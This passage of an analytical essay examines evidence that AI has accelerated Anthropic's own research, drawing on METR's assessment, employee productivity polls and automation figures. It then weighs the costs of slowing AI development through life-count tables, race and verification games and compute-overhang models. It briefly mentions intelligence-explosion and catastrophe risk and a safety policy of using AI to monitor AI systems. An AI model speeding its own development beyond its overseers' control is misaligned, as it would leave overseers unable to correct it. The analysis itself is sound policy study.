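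The first explanation matters because a ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 12 points, the ratio is only about 1.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warns that AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work.

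Outsiders can't examine the rest of the evidence. In METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

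His second reason is fair if the acceleration is dangerous, but it means readers have to take METR's word for a lot. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed their minds. But they still disagreed about how to interpret it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors.

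### A jump or a steeper line

Anthropic's public models alone allow a less dramatic interpretation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a leap of more than eight months of normal progress on the ECI. Leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If extra computing power produced the leap, later models might return to roughly the old pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate any score based on them.

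A one-time jump and a lasting rise in the pace of improvement can look identical at first. Suppose models had been gaining 10 points a year. If the pace doubles, they gain 10 points in the next six months. They also gain 10 points in that time if the pace stays the same but one large model adds a jump of 5 points. After a full year, the total gain is 20 points if the pace doubled and 15 if there was a single jump.

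Those later points come from Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. Mowshowitz says that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical report that accompanies the model. METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

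Public data can lag by months even if companies don't keep their results secret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. A constant four-month delay would shift the public trend without changing its slope, but outsiders would learn about any change in the slope four months late.

Three models are still a small sample for identifying a new trend. The best public ECI score has risen steadily, so a doubled pace at Anthropic need not mean a doubled pace for the industry. Part of Anthropic's rise could come from catching up with its competitors and then overtaking them.

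### How much of the rise AI caused

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce its models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises why other ordinary explanations are also inadequate. A burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted so long. A breakthrough, for example, raises scores once, and researchers then need another to sustain the faster pace.

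METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and calls this figure very uncertain. Most of its reasoning is redacted. It also thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

An acceleration of 1.9 of which AI caused 80% doesn't mean that AI made progress 1.9 times as fast. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.72:

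1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The table applies the same calculation to other overall figures, and to a smaller share for AI.

| Overall pace, as a multiple of the old pace | Pace from AI's contribution alone, if AI caused 80% of the rise | If AI caused 50% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
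| 2.8 (high end) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Even 1.72 is probably too high as an average for the year, because the 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025 but the 80% applies only to the most recent part, when AI contributed most.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that METR's 80% is too high for the present as well. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final models, and faster growth in the first kind of computing power could speed up progress even if the second kind grew as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

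software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and computing power both triple, software progress triples too. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and computing power for 45%. Multiplying labour's 55% by METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He says the result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

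The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on how the company actually divided its chips could overturn it. If AI's help made the extra chips worth using, AI also indirectly caused some of the progress made with them. But AI research can't speed itself up for long through chips that somebody else has to make. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports laws that restrict computing power for research, such as the cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

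### If researchers work twelve times as fast

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

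METR has criticised such surveys before. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that catastrophe from the models of that time was very unlikely, but found the evidence inadequate. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In METR's own survey (2026), people typically said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gains may differ because people use the extra speed on less valuable work, as when a programmer who can now produce charts in minutes produces many that nobody needs.

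Work that AI can't speed up also limits the total gain. A researcher who spends half her time coding could truthfully report that AI makes her code twelve times faster, and still get through her work as a whole less than twice as fast.

Code output has the same weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its engineers' code almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa's estimate of a more than twofold gain assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The paper considers a gain of that size very unlikely with the models of the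 time.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a very large gain is plausible now. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backwards from the doubled pace.

1. Better methods and more training compute both improve models. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power is growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
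2. Researchers' labour is only one input to better methods, and chips for experiments are the other. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips hasn't sped up, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the faster pace takes more and more labour to sustain. After several months of it, Cotra puts the necessary gain at perhaps tenfold.

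She points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain that employees report. The agreement is less impressive if Tadepalli is right about chips. When computing power for research rises in step with labour, a threefold labour gain is enough to improve methods three times as fast, so a ninefold gain is not needed. The same doubling of Anthropic's pace could therefore come from researchers who are three or ten times as productive, depending on how many experiments they could run.

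### What AI does on its own

None of these gains requires AI to work without people. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting researchers, not by making fully independent contributions, although METR saw signs that independent work will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Amodei writes in his November 30 essay, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that AI can't yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".

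AI companies also publish their own automation figures. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work counted in the 26%, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the research may well keep rising, but six months of growth is a weak basis for predicting the last part of the rise to full automation. Companies tend to automate the easiest work first, and Tadepalli's model of research suggests that the last few tasks can matter far more than their number implies.

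OpenAI claimed in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. These are the company's own judgements, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

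### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reaches it when it makes, or expects to make, two years of ordinary progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring further speed-up. Because the overall pace must double, Anthropic could reach the threshold even if AI's own contribution were only a factor of 1.72. Doubling researchers' productivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to reach it.

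In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models had begun to score near the top of its most concrete tests. Once models reach the top of a test, it can't detect further improvement.

The confidential version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the report implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so "about 2" would have described the estimate better than "less than 2".

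METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The company then revised its documents for investors twice in just over two weeks. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

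A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the research is heading rather than a single model. Basing the decision on expected progress is sensible when benchmark scores arrive months after the research that produced them. But Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its forecasts were among the evidence that METR couldn't publish. McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks.

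The announcement's practical consequences include the policy's plans, described by Zinner, to keep records of critical development work and to use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

### What the November report changes in Naam's case

Ramez Naam published his case against an intelligence explosion about six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he doubts that even fully automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. Naam argues that the data show no runaway acceleration, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He reads AI's results on real research tasks from OpenAI as having stayed flat.

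METR's assessment is good evidence that progress has accelerated at one company, Anthropic. Naam could not have seen this in September, because the clearest signs were in models that Anthropic had not released. His description of the most capable public models still fits the ECI, which has risen at nearly the same rate for two years.

Naam's argument about diminishing returns is stronger, and Cotra's calculation supports it. If researchers have become ten times as productive but the company's overall pace has only doubled, most of the gain in labour has gone into overcoming other limits. Cotra and Naam also agree that AI has to keep getting more helpful just to maintain the same pace of progress. They disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the problems get harder.

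The doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic has been adding people and chips. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep speeding up progress with both held fixed. The employees' polls don't show it either, even if their answers are accurate. A twelvefold gain would reach the threshold of 15% per ECI point only if the internal model scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it.

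Naam's estimate that the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself is now harder to judge. He asked for better data, and METR then collected some that it can't publish. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and says it isn't confident in its current view.

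Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single rise from 1 to 1.9 isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. Anthropic's models will gain many more AECI points in the year to October 2027 than in the year before if the acceleration is compounding, and about as many if Anthropic has moved to a new but steady pace.

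## Does delay cost more than it saves?

Evidence that AI progress has sped up doesn't show whether the speedup is good. Many accelerationists argue for speed by pointing to the consequences of delay. They say that people will die waiting for cures, that a less careful rival will take the lead, and that chips will accumulate during a pause, causing progress to jump when it ends. These arguments depend on different claims about how AI progress works.

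### What a year costs in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make. Andreessen's manifesto says deaths that AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

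About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. If AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

| What AI would do | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
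|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| Prevent every death, but add only 10 years to each life | 0.19 points |
| Prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| Prevent every death, with all future generations counted | less than 0.0000001 points |

The second row counts years of life, assuming that extinction would shorten each person's life by 40 years. The last row uses a figure from Bostrom's earlier work.

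If delay doesn't reduce the risk, there is no break-even point, because a year in which safety researchers learn nothing useful still results in up to 60 million deaths. The starting risk matters too. If it is 10% and a year of work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point and the delay is worthwhile even in the first row. If it is 2%, the year's work would have to remove more than a third of it for the delay to be worthwhile.

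This total is the same whether the cures arrive suddenly or gradually. Suppose AI prevents 6 million deaths in its first year, 12 million in its second, and so on up to 60 million. Delaying it by a year then means 6 million more deaths in each of ten years, which is again 60 million.

Slower AI development might not delay every step in getting new treatments to patients. Biologists could still use existing models under a limit on frontier models, and a better model would do little to speed up a cure where hospital budgets are the main constraint. The argument that delay leads to lost lives therefore depends on AI speeding up medicine, which doesn't follow from AI speeding up AI research.

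People who make the strongest version of this argument also can't easily dismiss the danger, because an AI that could end most deaths within a few years would be far more powerful than today's systems. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards also seems the most likely to threaten human existence.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. The galaxies around ours could support so many people that, on his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

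He nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who gives possible future people the same weight as living ones. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. One percent of even one billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

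Few people go that far, but the break-even falls even with a shorter view. Counting only the next nine generations along with people alive today, at 8 billion people per generation, multiplies the lives at stake by ten and lowers the figure in the first row of the table from 0.75 points to 0.075.

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves out future generations. He explained in 2003 that this view favours speed because humanity's survival isn't enough for people alive today, who also have to live long enough to benefit. He doesn't claim that the paper settles the best date all things considered. Choosing between this view and one that includes future generations is a question of value.

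### What faster growth is worth

Delay also postpones any increase in income. Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for an AI that raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being if γ is 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2.

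| Benefit of AI | Highest acceptable risk, γ close to 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, since an extra year remains valuable however rich a person is.

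These limits compare using AI with never using it, so they don't show what is lost by delaying it. If the risk would fall from 20% now to 15% next year, waiting may be better even though both figures are below the 29% limit. Under Jones's assumptions, postponing the faster growth by one year is worthwhile if it cuts a small extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points when γ is 2, or 0.7 points when γ is 1. Lost income is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than lost lives, unless people value extra money unusually highly.

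Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk to about 90% if AI halves the death rate. The same distinction explains why this seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. In Jones's comparison, a society that refuses AI denies longer lives to every later generation, whereas a one-year delay denies them for only a year.

Governments can also spend money to reduce the risk, which needn't delay any cures. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Someone could consistently oppose any delay and still want far more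 safety research, provided that the spending produces results quickly enough.

### How long to wait

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. He assumes that people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Both figures come from comparing launching now with never launching.

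He then asks how long to wait to maximize life expectancy if safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
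| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rapid safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless. The longest delays come in between.

These figures exaggerate the cost of a short wait. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of the eight months in the table, or somewhat less than 11 years after accounting for the ageing of the population. His method can therefore support a much longer delay than he suggests.

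Accelerationists' strongest reply is that a pause might never end. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would lose 97% of the years they could have had if a ban outlasted them all. A 1% chance of a one-year pause turning into such a ban would therefore take more years from them, on average, than the one-year delay itself. The American ban on supersonic flight lasted half a century, so the fear isn't absurd. But it is a better reason to make pauses expire automatically than to reject them altogether.

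Bostrom recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would hurry until they had a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the real system. He also argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. Häggström is 58, but in *full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

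The advice works only if developers can stop when they reach the harbour. Bostrom notes that the leaders are at most a few months ahead of their competitors, so a developer that stops alone may soon be overtaken.

### If a less careful rival takes the lead

Suppose a careful country runs a 10% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 6% if it slows down, while its rival would run a 25% risk. If the rival had no chance of winning the race against the careful country at full speed, slowing down lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance stays below about one in five, and raises it above that.

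American opponents of a pause usually have China in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence.

If the leader in AI development pauses, a follower may take longer to catch up than the size of the gap suggests, because it has been learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to learn from as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism suggests that a leader could pause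 alone for a while and stay ahead, though by a smaller margin.

A simple game shows when two countries would both pace. Suppose they are equally advanced, and the first to get superintelligence receives a payoff of 100 while the other receives 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A country that races alone wins. Each country that races adds a separate 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, a figure taken from Roussel and colleagues, and pacing adds none. The table gives one country's average payoff.

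| Loss in a catastrophe | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 70 | −15 | 8 | both race |
| 260 | 50 | 46 | −39 | −36 | both pace, or both race |
| 400 | 50 | 25 | −60 | −75 | both pace |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer pacing together to racing together. In the middle row, each country does what it expects its rival to do. In the bottom row, a country paces even if its rival races, because a second racer would make catastrophe too likely.

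Mutual pacing is stable when the loss exceeds 233, and pacing is the better choice against a racing rival when it exceeds 283. If the loser gets 30 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, the threshold for stable mutual pacing falls to 133.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that rivals will cut safety to the minimum. But the prisoner's dilemma behind this conclusion follows from how the paper measures each country's security, as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That measure doesn't account for a catastrophe that destroys both countries.

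Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where one country is ahead of another. The leader may pause because it fears catastrophe, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. Pacing is hardest to sustain when the two are almost level, because a small sprint can then decide who wins.

The outcome of these games depends on how bad the governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear one. That is weak evidence of what the governments believe, since officials in both Washington and Beijing have rejected pacing. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

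The race argument depends on a kind of acceleration that makes a short lead decisive. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead is always twice as capable as its rival. If capability instead follows the runaway curve 24/(24 − *t*), with *t* in months, the same lead makes it 1.5 times as capable in month 12 and seven times as capable in month 23. Coming first matters most if an intelligence explosion is near, but that is also when a catastrophe is most likely and hardest to correct.

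### What verification changes

In the top row of the game, a country that promises to pace can raise its payoff from 50 to 70 by racing in secret. If inspectors catch it early enough for its rival to start racing too, its payoff falls to 8. Cheating therefore lowers the country's expected payoff once the chance of timely discovery exceeds about one in three. Inspection can thus make pacing stable even if neither government becomes more afraid of AI.

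The inspection is worthwhile if each country loses less from it than the 42 points it gains when both pace instead of racing. More generally, Gan states that an agreement can hold if neither country loses more from monitoring than it gains from cooperation. Both countries could still end up racing, so their governments have to reach the agreement. Bostrom suggests a limited version in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

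Verification has to detect cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that under near-real-time verification, a cheater would have to gain that advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Annual inspections would give a cheater far more time.

Growing computing power makes this harder as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months even though both countries have stopped improving their models. A follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Countries must then pay for more monitoring, and by month 19 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly month 32, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.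 Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the agreement to about month 25. Neither cheaper monitoring nor joint research would be enough for the five-year pause between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

The same stock of chips creates a danger even if nobody cheats. When a pause ends, companies can use all the chips they accumulated, so progress may jump. AI researchers call this an overhang. Bostrom warns that the jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

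Gan's assumptions show how large the effect could be. He assumes that, without a pause, AI would take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. He also assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of research at any given level of AI capability. Suppose companies pause for two years just before this 18-month period, then resume at full speed, with computing power doubling every six months.

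| Growth in computing power during the pause | Computing power at the end | Length of the takeoff | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every year | 4 times | 11 months | 17 months |
| None | unchanged | 18 months | 24 months |

In the first row, the two-year pause delays the result by little more than a year and makes the takeoff almost three times as fast. The last row has no jump. Chip purchases might well slow during a real pause, because companies buy many of their chips expecting to sell access to better models. But they could also keep buying chips to serve customers with existing models, or to be ready for the restart.

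Governments can avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they let the computing power for research grow from its old level at its old rate, the takeoff takes 18 months again, however many chips companies own. But every company and country would want to use its spare chips first, so a gradual restart needs the same trust and verification as the pause itself. A lasting speed limit has an advantage here because it has no end date for companies to wait for.

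Safety knowledge also accumulates during a pause. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger of every later model. If that were right, a fast restart after two years could still be much safer than no pause. In his model, faster progress raises the danger in any given month, but it makes a given gain in capability more dangerous only because researchers have less time to learn. People who worry about an overhang fear that a sudden jump also makes each gain riskier in itself.

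New methods may accumulate less than chips do during a pause, because researchers who can't run large experiments won't know which ideas work in large models. Small experiments may still yield methods that need fewer chips. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers, and governments can no longer enforce any limit.

The overhang argument is strongest if AI progress depends mainly on chips, because factories can keep making them while nobody trains a frontier model. If progress comes mainly from AI improving AI, a pause prevents many of those improvements from accumulating. Companies could still use the stored chips after the pause to run many more automated researchers at once.
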